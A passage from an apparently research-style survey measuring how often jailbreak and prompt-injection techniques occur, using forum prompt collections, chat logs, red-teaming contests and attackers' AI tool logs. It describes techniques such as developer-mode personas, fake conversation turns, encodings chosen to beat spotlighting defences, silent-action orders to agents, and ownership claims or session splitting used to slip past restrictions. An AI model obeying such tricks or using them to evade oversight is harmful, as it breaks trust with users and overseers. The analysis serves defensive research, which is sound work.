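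Researchers can avoid double counting by splitting each attack among its labels or by keeping only the dominant label, but either choice can change the ranking. Suppose that 60 out of 100 attacks combine a persona with an order to ignore the rules, while the other 40 only use an encoding. If every label counts in full, encoding is the least common technique, with 40 labels against 60 for each of the others. If each attack counts once, split equally among its labels, encoding comes first, with 40 against 30 for each of the others. If coders treat the persona as dominant, it gets 60, the order to ignore the rules disappears from the data, and the effective number of techniques falls from 2.9 to 1.9.

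The Sapienza data show the same effect for techniques. Among attacks that used only one technique, the most common was benign context framing (presenting the request as research, for instance), with 51 dialogues. In combined attacks, the most common was role play, with 331. Calling either technique the students' favourite would be misleading without specifying the kind of attack.

Good-Turing also has a version for attacks with multiple labels. Böhme divides the number of techniques that occur in exactly one attack by the total number of labels, instead of by the number of attacks. The result estimates the share of future labels that will be new. The share of future attacks that include a new technique may be higher, since each attack can have several labels.

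### Attempts, people, successes and harm

Each of these choices assigns a weight to every attempt. A family's share is the total weight of its attempts divided by the total weight of all attempts. The shares describe the traffic a defender sees if every attempt has a weight of 1, and only the successful attempts if failures have a weight of 0.

A few persistent users can dominate a log, so a researcher who wants to describe people can give each person one vote and divide it among that person's attempts. The Sapienza students averaged 28 dialogues each, and a student who used one trick all session would have added far more to its count than a student who tried it once. Another option is to count how many people used each technique at least once. By this measure, benign context framing was the most common technique in the Sapienza study, used by 36 of the 48 students. Dialogues by the same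 student tend to resemble each other, so 1,364 dialogues from 48 students are weaker evidence about attackers in general than 1,364 dialogues from different people. Margins of error should therefore be calculated by resampling students rather than dialogues.

Harm is the hardest weight to apply. The Sapienza tasks included eliciting both gender bias and instructions for physical harm, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. Harm may also be far more concentrated than attempts. If one attempt in a thousand does more damage than all the rest combined, its technique family accounts for most of the harm even if hardly anyone uses it. Each family's share of harm then depends on a few cases, and one new incident could reverse the ranking.

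The number of known variants of a technique doesn't measure how often attackers use it. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) sorts documented attacks into a taxonomy with 507 lowest-level categories, of which 132 are forms of obfuscation, more than for any other technique group. In the Sapienza challenge, encoding and obfuscation ranked sixth of seven families by use. The two schemes define obfuscation differently and the students were attacking a single small model, but the contrast illustrates how researchers can devise dozens of ciphers that attackers rarely use.

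### Why removing duplicates is a problem

Duplicate texts are evidence of how much attackers reuse prompts, but data scientists routinely delete them because they distort the training and testing of classifiers. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 people paste the same DAN prompt into a chatbot and the other 100 each write their own. The shared prompt accounts for 90% of the attempts, and the effective number of templates is 1.2. After deduplication, the DAN prompt is just one of 101 texts and the effective number rises to 101, which makes it look as if the attackers reused almost nothing.

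Deduplication also distorts the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next attempt uses a new template. In the full data, 100 templates occur exactly once among 1,000 attempts, so the estimate is 10%. After deduplication, every template occurs exactly once, so the estimate is 100%.

Keeping every row is also a mistake, because the same attempt may appear more than once if two datasets include it, a user's browser sent it again, or a test suite generated thousands of variants from one pattern. Repeated rows of unknown origin, including the many duplicates in the datasets behind PIAtlas, can't be treated as evidence that attackers copied anything. The sensible rule is to delete repeated records of one attempt and keep separate attempts that use the same text. That requires timestamps and some way of telling users apart, which many public datasets lack. Researchers who have removed duplicates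 for another purpose can still help by publishing how many times each text occurred.

In the Sapienza study, Giarrusso and colleagues describe their 1,364 dialogues as "unique branches" of conversations, which suggests that they dropped exact repeats. Only 22 of the dialogues use DAN prompts. That could mean that few students pasted a DAN prompt, or that several pasted the same one and the copies were removed. The study's table of technique families is therefore reasonable evidence of which mechanisms students preferred, but poor evidence of how often they copied prompts.

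### How a heavy head and a long tail coexist

Attempts can be concentrated in a few common techniques and still include many rare ones, because the common techniques are usually measured by their share of attempts and the rare ones by how many there are. Suppose that in 10,000 attempts, ten techniques occur 900 times each and another 1,000 occur once each. The top ten account for 90% of attempts, and the effective number of techniques (the inverse of the Herfindahl index) is about 12. Yet 99% of the techniques occur only once, and by the Good-Turing estimate about one in ten further attempts will use a technique not seen before. The rare techniques barely affect the effective number, because the Herfindahl index squares each technique's share, so reporting only that number would hide them.

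Attackers could easily produce this pattern. Most people copy what others say works, which increases the share of the most common techniques, while a minority experiment and produce many techniques that nobody else picks up. Conventional hacking has a similar structure. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) examines attacks that reach their victims through the software components they depend on. It found a stable core of techniques in most of its attack scenarios, along with others specific to certain scenarios.

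Rare techniques may also be numerous but account for few attempts. Twelve hours into one of Böhme's tests, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths through an image-processing program, including 447 it had taken only once. A standard formula, based on how many paths had occurred once and how many twice, implied that roughly 1,400 paths remained undiscovered, more than a fifth of the total. But the Good-Turing estimate of the share of inputs that would follow a new path was 447 divided by 63.6 million, or about seven in a million. The number of unseen paths was also much harder to estimate than their share of inputs. The estimated total fell from about 6,400 paths at twelve hours to 5,408 after a week. For jailbreaks, too, it is safer to estimate the share of attempts that will use an unfamiliar technique than the number of such techniques.

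## What ordinary users share and type

Many people who use chatbots have tried to jailbreak one. In the survey behind *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 168 men and 60 women said they had, which is about 32% of the men and 16% of the women who used chatbots, going by the paper's percentages. Many wanted to explore the chatbot's boundaries, entertain themselves or get information it had refused to give. Very recent and very long-term users tried it more often than others.

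Evidence about ordinary users comes from prompts they post for others to copy and from conversations logged on research platforms. One detailed study of each shows which techniques these users try. The posted prompts date from December 2022 to December 2023, and the study of logged conversations came out in 2024, so both describe attacks on models that companies have long since replaced. A larger study of chat logs from 2025 measures how complex the attempts are but doesn't count techniques.

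### Prompts that people post

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two public datasets. They counted 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mainly because users had tagged them that way or posted them somewhere devoted to jailbreaking. The counts for the individual sources add up to 1,405, so a prompt that appeared on both Reddit and Discord seems to count twice. On the page that accompanies the data, *In-The-Wild Jailbreak Prompts on LLMs*, the researchers recommend removing duplicates before training a model, but the duplicates are useful for measuring reuse.

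To find prompts with a common origin, Shen and colleagues compared every pair by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. They linked two prompts if their similarity was above 0.5, which was true of only about 4,500 of the roughly 986,000 pairs (0.457%). They then used the Louvain algorithm, a standard method for finding clusters in networks, to sort the linked prompts into 131 groups of similar texts, which they called "communities". Three other algorithms found between 127 and 140 communities, so the choice of algorithm made little difference to the number.

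Most communities were tiny, and they differed greatly from the few large ones:

| Average per community | Large communities | Small communities (fewer than nine prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Sources where the prompts appeared | 7 | 2 |
| Accounts that shared them | 24 | 2 |
| Days in circulation | 208 | 42 |

The small communities made up 90.84% of the total. (That is 119 out of 131, which would leave twelve large ones, but the paper describes eleven.)

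The numbers of accounts put limits on the share of prompts that the eleven large communities held. The accounts that Shen and colleagues list for these communities add up to 284, though some people may be counted more than once. If every account contributed at least one prompt to each community it appears in, the eleven held at least 284 prompts, or 20% of the collection. A total of 803 accounts shared jailbreaks, so at least 519 contributed nothing to the eleven. Since those accounts' prompts must lie outside the eleven, the eleven held at most 886 prompts, or 63%. An even spread over 131 communities would have given any eleven of them about 8%. Posted templates were therefore concentrated, but more than a third of them belonged to no large community.

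Much of this tail came from the 632 accounts, out of 803, that shared jailbreaks only once. Shen and colleagues conclude that most sharers were amateurs. Another 28 accounts (3.5%) shared jailbreaks for more than 100 days. They averaged nine prompts each, for a total of about 250, or 18% of the collection. The most prolific of them refined and shared 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days. It quickly moved from attacking GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Bard.

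The large communities grew as people copied prompts from one site to another. The earliest community, made up of the original DAN prompt and its close variants, first appeared on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023. A month later, variants were appearing on other forums and on Discord. Prompts usually reached websites last, on average 23 days after Reddit or Discord, but from September 2023 more than three quarters of newly posted jailbreaks came from websites.

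Some of these sites made popular prompts easier to find. Users of JailbreakChat, one of the three websites in the collection, could vote for prompts that worked and against prompts that failed, and the site listed those with the most net votes near the top. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), the top prompt on 9 June 2023 was Dev Mode v2, one of a type that tells ChatGPT to act as if it were in a special developer mode. Prompts of this type also form the community with the most accounts in Shen and colleagues' data. Newcomers to JailbreakChat would have seen the most popular prompts first, which probably helped those prompts stay popular.

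### Popular prompts share techniques and work only slightly better

Edit distance finds copied text, so it can put two prompts in different communities even if they use the same technique, as happened with DAN. Shen and colleagues list the ten most characteristic words or phrases for each of the eleven large communities, and "dan" comes first in four of the lists. A fifth list, which includes "betterdan", belongs to a community whose prompts ask for two answers, the second from a character who always contradicts the first. Prompts in one of the eleven communities set up a fictional world that works like a virtual machine. In PIAtlas, the taxonomy of prompt injections described earlier, personas, simulated machines and fictional worlds would all belong to the scenario framing class. The posted prompts would therefore look more concentrated if they were counted by technique family instead of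 by text.

When Shen and colleagues mapped all 15,140 prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks were close to harmless prompts about games, players and stories. Those harmless prompts often asked ChatGPT to play a character, which is also a common jailbreak strategy.

Many prompts also combine techniques. Prompts in the developer mode community order the model to ignore its earlier instructions, claim that a special mode is active, say that the model is too out of date to have information about this mode, and require it to make up an answer when it doesn't have one. They average 934 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 426 in the original DAN community.

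Shen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts spread because users want to pass on what works. They tested this indirectly, with five prompts from each of the eleven large communities and 129 random prompts from the rest. The tests used 390 questions that OpenAI's policies forbade, and another language model judged whether each reply answered the question.

| Prompts tested on GPT-3.5 | Average success rate | Prompts that succeeded more than 95% of the time |
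|---|---|---|
| None (the bare question) | 41.0% | |
| 55 from large communities | 68.5% | 15 (27%) |
| 129 from other communities | 64.4% | 16 (12%) |

The popular prompts' average advantage is only about four percentage points, but they were twice as likely to be extremely reliable. Users may therefore have been good at recognizing the very best prompts but little better than chance at sorting the rest. Luck, early posting and a place near the top of a list could explain much of the remaining popularity. An unpopular prompt could be just as dangerous as a famous one. Of the 129 obscure prompts, 16 worked nearly every time, at least until OpenAI updated the model in November 2023.

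### Prompts that people type

Forum posts show what people offer to others. To see what they actually type, *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) uses the two public chat logs introduced earlier, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The researchers wanted a large supply of real jailbreak techniques, which they call tactics, for building new attacks and training models to resist them. They extracted the tactics in five steps:

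1. They took single-turn conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt or the reply as harmful.
2. They sent each prompt to Tulu2-7B, a small model with light safety training, and kept the prompt only if a safety classifier judged the new reply harmful. This left 16,854 queries.
3. They read about 200 of the queries and wrote definitions of 35 tactics.
4. GPT-4 listed every tactic in each query, and wrote a new definition whenever it found one that was not among the 35.
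5. An encoder compared the definitions by meaning, and those with a similarity above a threshold of 0.75 went into the same cluster.

They also extracted tactics from other collections, including 666 of the forum prompts gathered by Shen and colleagues and 500 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public safety-training dataset.

| Collection | Queries | Mentions per query | Mentions of tactics | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
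| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 7,873 | 5.49 | 43,220 | 2,526 |
| WildChat | 8,981 | 6.93 | 62,218 | 3,903 |
| Both logs | 16,854 | 6.26 | 105,438 | 5,688 |
| Forum prompts | 666 | 6.57 | 4,378 | 510 |
| HH-RLHF | 500 | 1.77 | 884 | 66 |

The researchers interpret the 5,688 clusters as evidence of diversity and point out that the 20 largest contain only a small fraction of all the tactics. But the most common themes are familiar: role play, coded language, fictional characters, detailed characters, "surrogate modality" (asking for the harmful content as a play script or a data file, for example), denial of ethical constraints, rule breaking and using third parties.

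New clusters kept appearing at a similar rate as more data was added, which supports the case for a long tail. LMSYS-Chat-1M alone produced about 58 clusters per 1,000 mentions. WildChat added another 3,162 clusters, or about 51 per 1,000 additional mentions. If the users of both sites had used the same small set of tactics, WildChat should have added far fewer. Unlike the labelling model for PIAtlas, GPT-4 could report tactics that were not on its list, so this result isn't simply a product of a closed set of labels.

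The count depends heavily on what GPT-4 was told to look for. The 35 starting tactics include asking politely, requesting a particular writing style and adding irrelevant instructions, such as a demand for a very long story with plenty of dialogue. Someone who wants a long story may ask for one without trying to get around a safeguard. The researchers stress that these users were not instructed to break the system. Even the HH-RLHF prompts, which they consider too simple to prepare a model for real attacks, averaged 1.77 tactics each. Some of the 105,438 mentions therefore describe ordinary features of a request, which vary with people's tastes.

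The list also divides techniques finely. It has separate entries for playing an evil bot, playing a sexual character, having a personality favourable to the request, and contrasting a good bot with a bad one. All four would come under the persona technique in PIAtlas. When GPT-4 then wrote thousands of new definitions, small differences in wording could separate tactics that a human reader would group together. For instance, the example for the mined tactic "shielding responsibility" is a request set in a hypothetical world without privacy laws, which could just as easily belong to the cluster for fictional scenarios.

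### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Shen and colleagues describe a few large communities surrounded by many small ones, whereas *WILDTEAMING at Scale* describes thousands of tactics with no dominant group. They were counting different things in different material:

| | Posted prompts | Logged prompts |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers grouped | The full text of each prompt | The definition of each tactic in a prompt |
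| Which prompts they included | Those that users labelled or posted as jailbreaks | Those flagged as harmful that also worked on a weak model |
| Rule for grouping | Similar spelling, with a threshold of 0.5 | Similar meaning, with a threshold of 0.75 |
| Groups found | 131 | 5,688 |

Both teams analysed prompts from the same forum collection, which helps separate the effect of the method from the effect of the material. Shen and colleagues sorted all 1,405 prompts into 131 communities, while the WildTeaming method produced 510 clusters from only 666 of them. The method alone can therefore make a fairly concentrated collection look diverse. Much of the difference arises because WildTeaming breaks each prompt into six or seven tactics, each of which can start a new cluster.

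The 20 largest clusters account for a small share of mentions, but most queries could still contain at least one of these clusters, because the average query contains 6.26 mentions. For example, a cluster with 5% of the mentions would appear in 31% of the queries if no query mentioned it twice.

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* offers some evidence for this. Among the 15 largest clusters of tactics, the less common tactics often appeared alongside a few dominant ones, such as fictional justifications and specific, detailed instructions. If the same is true of the smaller clusters, much of the tail consists of unusual details added to a common type of story. For example, the user who asks a talkative librarian for the murderer's name may also demand that the answer rhyme. A classifier trained to recognize the storytelling frame might still catch that attempt, even if no earlier attempt had asked for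 rhyme.

### What happens when rare tactics are combined

The researchers used their collection to build new attacks. Their program picks several tactics at random and has a language model rewrite a plainly harmful request using all of them. Two filters then discard rewrites that are off topic or no longer harmful. The setup that worked best in their trials combined four tactics, always including one that supplies the opening words of the reply.

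WildTeaming succeeded against GPT-4 for 79.9% of 159 harmful requests. PAIR, an older automated method in which one model repeatedly revises its attack on another, succeeded for 78.6%. WildTeaming's advantage was much larger when the researchers sought several different attacks on the same request. The average of the success rates for finding one, two, three, four and five distinct attacks within 30 tries was 60.1% for WildTeaming and 44.9% for PAIR. The rarer user tactics are thus useful to an attacker who combines them systematically, but this laboratory result does not show how many ordinary users do so.

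Training on these composed attacks gives another clue about how much the posted and logged prompts have in common. The researchers trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model and tested them on the forum prompts of Shen and colleagues. The attacks succeeded 66.0% of the time against a version trained on general data with refusals removed. Adding plain harmful requests and their harmless lookalikes to the training data lowered the rate to 43.7%, and also adding composed attacks and harmless prompts that resembled them lowered it to 14.0%.

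Training on attacks composed from the logged tactics thus helped the model considerably in handling prompts from the forums. The most natural explanation is that forum users and chatbot users rely on many of the same tactics. If they had used largely separate ones, the training should have helped much less. The test was not completely independent, however, since some people in the logs had typed DAN prompts themselves.

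### Most attempts are no more complex than ordinary chat

Most people who try to get forbidden material may not use elaborate methods. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) sampled about 104,000 conversations from a collection of 2.2 million, drawn from six datasets that included both chat logs. They measured features such as length, variety of vocabulary, readability and how easily the text could be compressed. Jailbreak attempts scored much like normal conversations. In 36 comparisons, the average difference was 0.016 on a scale from −1 to 1, and only three differences were larger than 0.15. In WildChat, the only dataset with dates over a long period, users' messages did not become more complex over time.

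These results are hard to apply to techniques because the researchers defined jailbreaks by toxicity. They counted a conversation as an attempt if a program rated the user's messages as toxic, and as a success if the reply was toxic too. This rule includes users who merely insult the chatbot but misses those who politely ask it to play a chemist and give them a dangerous recipe. The comparison is therefore mainly between toxic and non-toxic conversations, and insults are unlikely to be especially complex.

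The definition probably also explains an apparent conflict with the forum data. Shen and colleagues found that posted jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, one and a half times the length of ordinary posted prompts, and that they grew longer month by month. People who post a template have usually prepared it for repeated use by adding rules and examples for the model to follow, which someone typing a crude request into a chatbot has no reason to do.

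Creo and colleagues conclude that users cannot get past a certain level of complexity. Even if that is right, it doesn't show whether users copy one another, since copied and original prompts can both be simple. They also found that none of their complexity measures followed a power law. That result describes how complexity varies between conversations, not whether a few techniques are much more common than the rest.

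### What people keep to themselves

The public record is skewed towards prompts that somebody wanted to share. The largest Reddit forum in the study by Shen and colleagues had 2.3 million members, but only 147 accounts there contributed to the collection of jailbreaks. Others may have copied a posted prompt hundreds of times without leaving a trace on the forum. A collection of posts is therefore likely to understate how often people use the most popular templates, even when it keeps duplicates.

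Some users also deliberately hide their prompts. On Discord, where outsiders need an invitation to see a server, Shen and colleagues found people asking others not to post prompts on public sites, so that AI companies would not notice them. Prompts built around an amoral character called Anarchy took 109 days to spread from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. This evidence covers only prompts that leaked or that researchers could see. Shen and colleagues found their Discord servers through a public directory and examined the 20 largest that matched "ChatGPT", so their sample excludes smaller or unlisted groups.

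Jin and colleagues built JailbreakHunter to look for private jailbreak prompts in chat logs. The program displays logged conversations together with 666 known jailbreak prompts, placing similar texts near each other. After filtering for harmful replies, an analyst can check whether a user's prompt resembles a known one. If it doesn't, the analyst has to read the conversation to tell whether the prompt is a private jailbreak or a plain request.

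It is hard to predict how private prompts would change this pattern. If people keep prompts secret because they invented them, the hidden attempts would add more rarely used prompts. But members of a closed group can also share one reliable template for months, which would add to the heavily reused ones. JailbreakHunter's comparison of logged prompts with known ones could at least measure open copying by counting the logged attempts that closely match an already posted template. Neither the 131 communities nor the 5,688 clusters provide that figure.

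## What contestants do against a live defence

Contest archives that include failed entries show what people try as well as what works. But the conditions are artificial, because the organisers choose the goal, allow unlimited retries and pay for results. Most of the large contests are also about prompt injection rather than jailbreaking.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes two predecessors of its own contest. HackAPrompt drew more than 600,000 attacks in 2023. Its players had to make a model drop its task and output a different text, such as "I have been PWNED". In Gandalf, a game from the company Lakera, players try to make a model reveal a secret password.

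The HackAPrompt and Gandalf contests are of limited use for measuring how much attempts cluster in a few techniques. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) compiled its list of techniques partly from contest entries and partly from earlier papers. The entries added previously undescribed attacks, but the list doesn't show how often players used each technique. The dataset in *Gandalf the Red* (2025) labels each attack by whether it extracted the password. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Lakera keeps its raw logs of over 40 million entries private. Published entries from Gandalf and a variant called Mosscap make up half of the distinct texts in the collection behind PIAtlas, but the two researchers did not label the techniques in any of them. Three later contests provide better evidence.

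### What the rules reward

In LLMail-Inject, contestants attacked a simulated e-mail assistant. Each wrote an e-mail to a user who would then ask the assistant to summarize recent messages or answer a question about them. To succeed, the e-mail had to make the assistant send a message to an address chosen by the organisers. Depending on the level, the contestants faced one of these defences:

- a classifier that examined the text of the e-mails
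- TaskTracker, which checked the model's internal activations for signs that it was drifting from the user's task
- a second language model acting as a judge
- spotlighting, which marked the e-mails as untrusted, partly by replacing the spaces between words with a short string
- all of these together

Contestants knew which defence they were facing, and there was no penalty for failing. After each try they learned whether the assistant had retrieved the e-mail, whether the defence had caught it and whether the assistant had tried to send the message.

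The scoring encouraged persistence. The value of a level fell by 15% with each team that solved it, so a level that three teams solved was worth about 26 times as much as one that 23 teams solved, not counting a small bonus for early solvers. Teams that beat the text classifier failed an average of 89 times first, and those that beat the judge failed an average of 506 times. Someone who risked losing their account would probably give up much sooner.

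Gray Swan AI ran the other two contests, both against AI agents that could use tools. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which divided $171,800 among contestants partly by their total number of successful attacks. That rule rewards anyone who finds one good template and applies it to every target. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which offered $40,000. Its contestants usually had to make an agent do something harmful without revealing it to the user.

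| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject, main phase | 621 | 370,724 | about 3,000 (0.8%) |
| AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge | almost 2,000 | about 1.8 million | over 62,000 (3.4%) |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 (3.2%) |

The success rate of about 2% mentioned earlier counts each distinct text once. It combines rates of 1.4% in LLMail-Inject and 4.9% in the SaTML CTF, a contest to extract a secret from a system prompt.

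### Benchmark templates and contest entries

Damianakis and Psounis used the six classes of PIAtlas to compare their 4,663 benchmark templates with 4,000 templates from the main phase of LLMail-Inject. The middle column below is calculated from their figures and leaves out Agent Security Bench, the test suite that supplied 2,000 near-identical templates.

| | All benchmarks | Without Agent Security Bench | LLMail-Inject |
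|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 32% | 76% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 52% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 24% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 15% | 12% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 9% | 69% |
| Templates with only one or two classes | 77% | 59% | 23% |
| Average number of classes | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

The typical benchmark template combines two classes and three techniques, and none has more than five classes. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attacks are shallow compositions. That fits the tests researchers write, but not the contest, where more than three quarters of the templates combine at least three classes.

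Attacks outside contests may need fewer classes of technique. The same researchers classified thirteen publicly disclosed incidents from 2024 to 2026, and none used more than three classes. Only one used obfuscation, or two counting documented variants. In many of these cases the instruction was plain, and the trick was in how it reached the model, for example in a hidden comment on a web page.

Both collections are concentrated in three classes, though not the same three. Excluding instruction manipulation, structural spoofing, obfuscation and social engineering account for 93% of the class labels in LLMail-Inject. The top three account for 85% in the benchmarks, where scenario framing replaces obfuscation. An even spread over five classes would give any three of them 60%. A defender who prepared for the top three classes in the benchmarks would have missed obfuscation, which appears in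 more than two thirds of the contest templates.

### Does adaptation explain the difference?

Damianakis and Psounis attribute the difference to attackers adapting to a defence they could observe, by relying more on faking the source of their text and disguising its content. They add that the finding rests on a single contest and needs replication. The comparison also can't show how attackers changed after they met a defence, because researchers wrote or generated the benchmark templates as test material, and the share of templates in each class reflects what the designers chose to include.

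Some of the differences between the benchmarks and the contest depend on particular test suites. Agent Security Bench contains no social engineering. Without that suite, the class makes up 52% of the benchmark templates, fairly close to its 67% share in the contest (an estimated 59% after correcting for labelling errors). The apparent fall in scenario framing has a similar cause, since BrowseSafe, a suite of attacks on browser agents, supplies about 87% of the benchmark templates in that class. With both suites removed, the share is about 5%, almost the same as in the contest. The gaps in structural spoofing and obfuscation remain large whichever suites are left out.

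The goal and the application could explain some of what remains. Someone writing to an e-mail assistant will naturally pose as a colleague with a reason for the request, which counts as social engineering. A fictional world is less useful for getting one ordinary message sent.

The sample also misrepresents what contestants tried. It comes from a set that includes every entry that triggered the e-mail tool in the main phase but only some of the others, so it over-represents attacks that at least partly worked. It counts each distinct template once, but contestants often submitted the same text several times. The two phases produced 461,640 submissions but only 208,095 distinct prompts. Contestants reused prompts on different levels, and sometimes on the same level because one of the models responded inconsistently. Conversely, one top-ranked team had a language model repeatedly rewrite a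 working e-mail, and about one in every 10 to 15 versions succeeded. Each version would count as a new prompt, although all of them came from one idea.

A comparison within the contest is better evidence that contestants adapted. The assistant tried to send the message in about 19% of the cases where a defence detected the attack, but in only 4% of the cases where it didn't. The attacks that worked best on the model were therefore easier to detect, and contestants had to disguise them, which made them less effective.

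Abdelnabi and colleagues collected the winners' own accounts of their attacks. One team used the same basic structure of fake conversation turns throughout and adapted it to each defence. It added longer fake e-mail threads to get past the judge and invented discussions of the summary for TaskTracker. For spotlighting, it translated the instructions into languages written without spaces, such as Japanese, which makes sense only as a response to a defence that changes the spaces. These accounts come from a handful of successful teams and may not describe the average contestant.

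The second phase can be roughly compared with the main phase. For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close paraphrases of earlier successful attacks. They also had a language model sort the distinct prompts that had not triggered the tool. In the main phase, 17% of these read like ordinary messages to a person, with no clear instruction to the assistant, compared with 43% in the second phase. (Both percentages are calculated from counts in Abdelnabi and colleagues.) This shift towards social engineering could reflect adaptation by contestants, but the arrival of 110 new teams and the simultaneous changes to several defences may also have contributed.

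### When no filter reads the text

Contestants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena also adapted to feedback, but the only defence they faced was the model's own training. The organisers had asked AI companies to switch off any separate filters they normally ran.

Dziemian and colleagues derived 27 strategies from the entries and labelled every attempt with the ones it used, four on average. The table shows the six most common strategies and four of the rarer ones, with shares calculated from the published counts.

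| Strategy | Share of attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing that the action is justified | 51% | 3.5% |
| Ordering the agent to act silently | 44% | 3.0% |
| Impersonating the user or an authority | 41% | 3.4% |
| Placing the instruction in legitimate content | 38% | 3.4% |
| Imitating a system prompt | 30% | 3.6% |
| Claiming urgency | 24% | 3.3% |
| Encoding or obfuscating the text | 9% | 3.4% |
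| Replacing the agent's persona | 5% | 3.3% |
| Faking the agent's own reasoning | 5% | 4.3% |
| Using a simulation, game or fiction | 3% | 3.7% |

Encoding and obfuscation appear in only 9% of the attempts. The obfuscation class in PIAtlas is broader, but adding every attempt that switched languages or redefined words would raise the figure to 22% at most, far below the 69% in LLMail-Inject. This supports a narrower version of the adaptation argument, that contestants disguise their text when something other than the model is inspecting it and mostly don't otherwise. Structural spoofing, which imitates the system's own formats, was common in both contests, so filters are less likely to explain its popularity. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also lists fake system prompts among the most common strategies in the 2025 challenge, but doesn't give a share.

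Orders to act silently rank second because most of the Arena's scenarios required the agent to conceal what it had done. Contestants would presumably have used far fewer of them without that requirement.

Personas and fictional settings together appear in fewer than 9% of the attempts. In the Sapienza study, where students mostly tried to get forbidden or biased answers from a chatbot, impersonation and fiction appeared in 51% of the dialogues. A technique family's popularity in injection contests is therefore a poor guide to its popularity in jailbreaking.

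Strategies in the Arena were moderately concentrated. The five most common accounted for 51% of all labels, compared with 19% if all 27 were equally common. The effective number of strategies was about 14. Counting successes instead of attempts would change little, because 24 of the 27 strategies succeeded between 3.0% and 4.3% of the time. Popularity was a poor sign of effectiveness. Faking the agent's reasoning had the highest success rate, but contestants used it a tenth as often as arguing that the action was justified.

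These shares mostly describe the 50 most active contestants, who made up about 11% of the total and accounted for roughly 88% of the activity. Dziemian and colleagues warn that a contestant who always used one strategy could skew the counts, and they made no correction for this. They removed repeated texts only when a contestant had used them on the same model and scenario, so a template pasted into 20 scenarios still counts 20 times. Keeping these repeats makes the data better for measuring reuse than the PIAtlas sample.

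### One template, many targets

Strategies are so broad that contestants who share one may write very different attacks. Both Gray Swan papers therefore looked for reused templates by linking successful attacks that had nearly the same text but worked in different scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that most attacks were closely tailored to one model and one harmful behaviour, but that a significant minority worked on many models and behaviours with minimal changes. One template, which had a slot for the harmful request, succeeded for 58% of the tested behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

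Dziemian and colleagues found five such groups in the Arena. The largest contained 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the agent's surroundings as a simulation with a fake control panel. These attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Their strategy produced the most widely reusable template in the contest but appeared in only 3% of attempts, so a defender who ranked strategies by frequency would have put it near the bottom.

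The template's success also had little to do with copying. One contestant wrote all 63 attacks, and three of the other four groups also came from one person each. The fourth, which covered the fewest scenarios, had nine authors, and its attacks used harmless content such as a job application to lead into the malicious command. Popular templates spread on forums because people copy them, but contestants competing for prizes have good reason to keep a working template to themselves and use it wherever they can.

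The five groups contain only 117 of the thousands of successful attacks, so close copies of these templates make up a small part of the total. The search would have missed contestants who kept an attack's structure but rewrote its text, as the team with the automated rewrites did in LLMail-Inject. Grouped by wording, the prompts in that contest were also widely scattered, with a modest concentration in the largest clusters, although three quarters of the sampled templates shared the device of faking the source. Abdelnabi and colleagues sorted all 208,095 distinct prompts into 500 clusters by the words they used. The 20 largest held between 1,000 and 3,000 prompts each, or together between 10% and 29% of the total, compared with 4% for an even spread. A second method left 92,615 prompts, or 45%, outside any cluster.

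An attack that beats a resistant model can often be reused unchanged on weaker ones, but an attack that beats a weak model will usually fail on a resistant one. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the Arena on other models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the contest, worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus.

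## What criminals and state-linked attackers do

The most direct evidence of how criminals use AI models comes from prompt logs that AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini stored on attackers' computers. Cisco Talos published a study of these logs in August 2026. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers had exposed them online by mistake. Some used AI to write malware, and some to run criminal operations on a larger scale. Others used it to search for software vulnerabilities, often to collect bug bounties.

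More than two thirds of the sampled attacks in the LLMail-Inject contest used obfuscation. Talos found no sophisticated encoding in the criminals' logs. Most of the time the user simply claimed to be allowed to do the work, and the model complied. The attackers relied on a few plain methods:

- claiming to own the equipment or network they were attacking
- describing the work as a bug bounty or a capture-the-flag contest (a hacking competition on practice systems)
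- splitting a risky job across several sessions and files
- writing a general permission into files that the model reads in every session
- replacing openly malicious verbs with neutral ones

Axios also reports that some hackers started a new session partway through a task to get past restrictions. Talos calls ownership claims one of the most common methods but doesn't publish counts, so we can't calculate a top-two share or an effective number of techniques from its study.

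### What a claim of permission achieves

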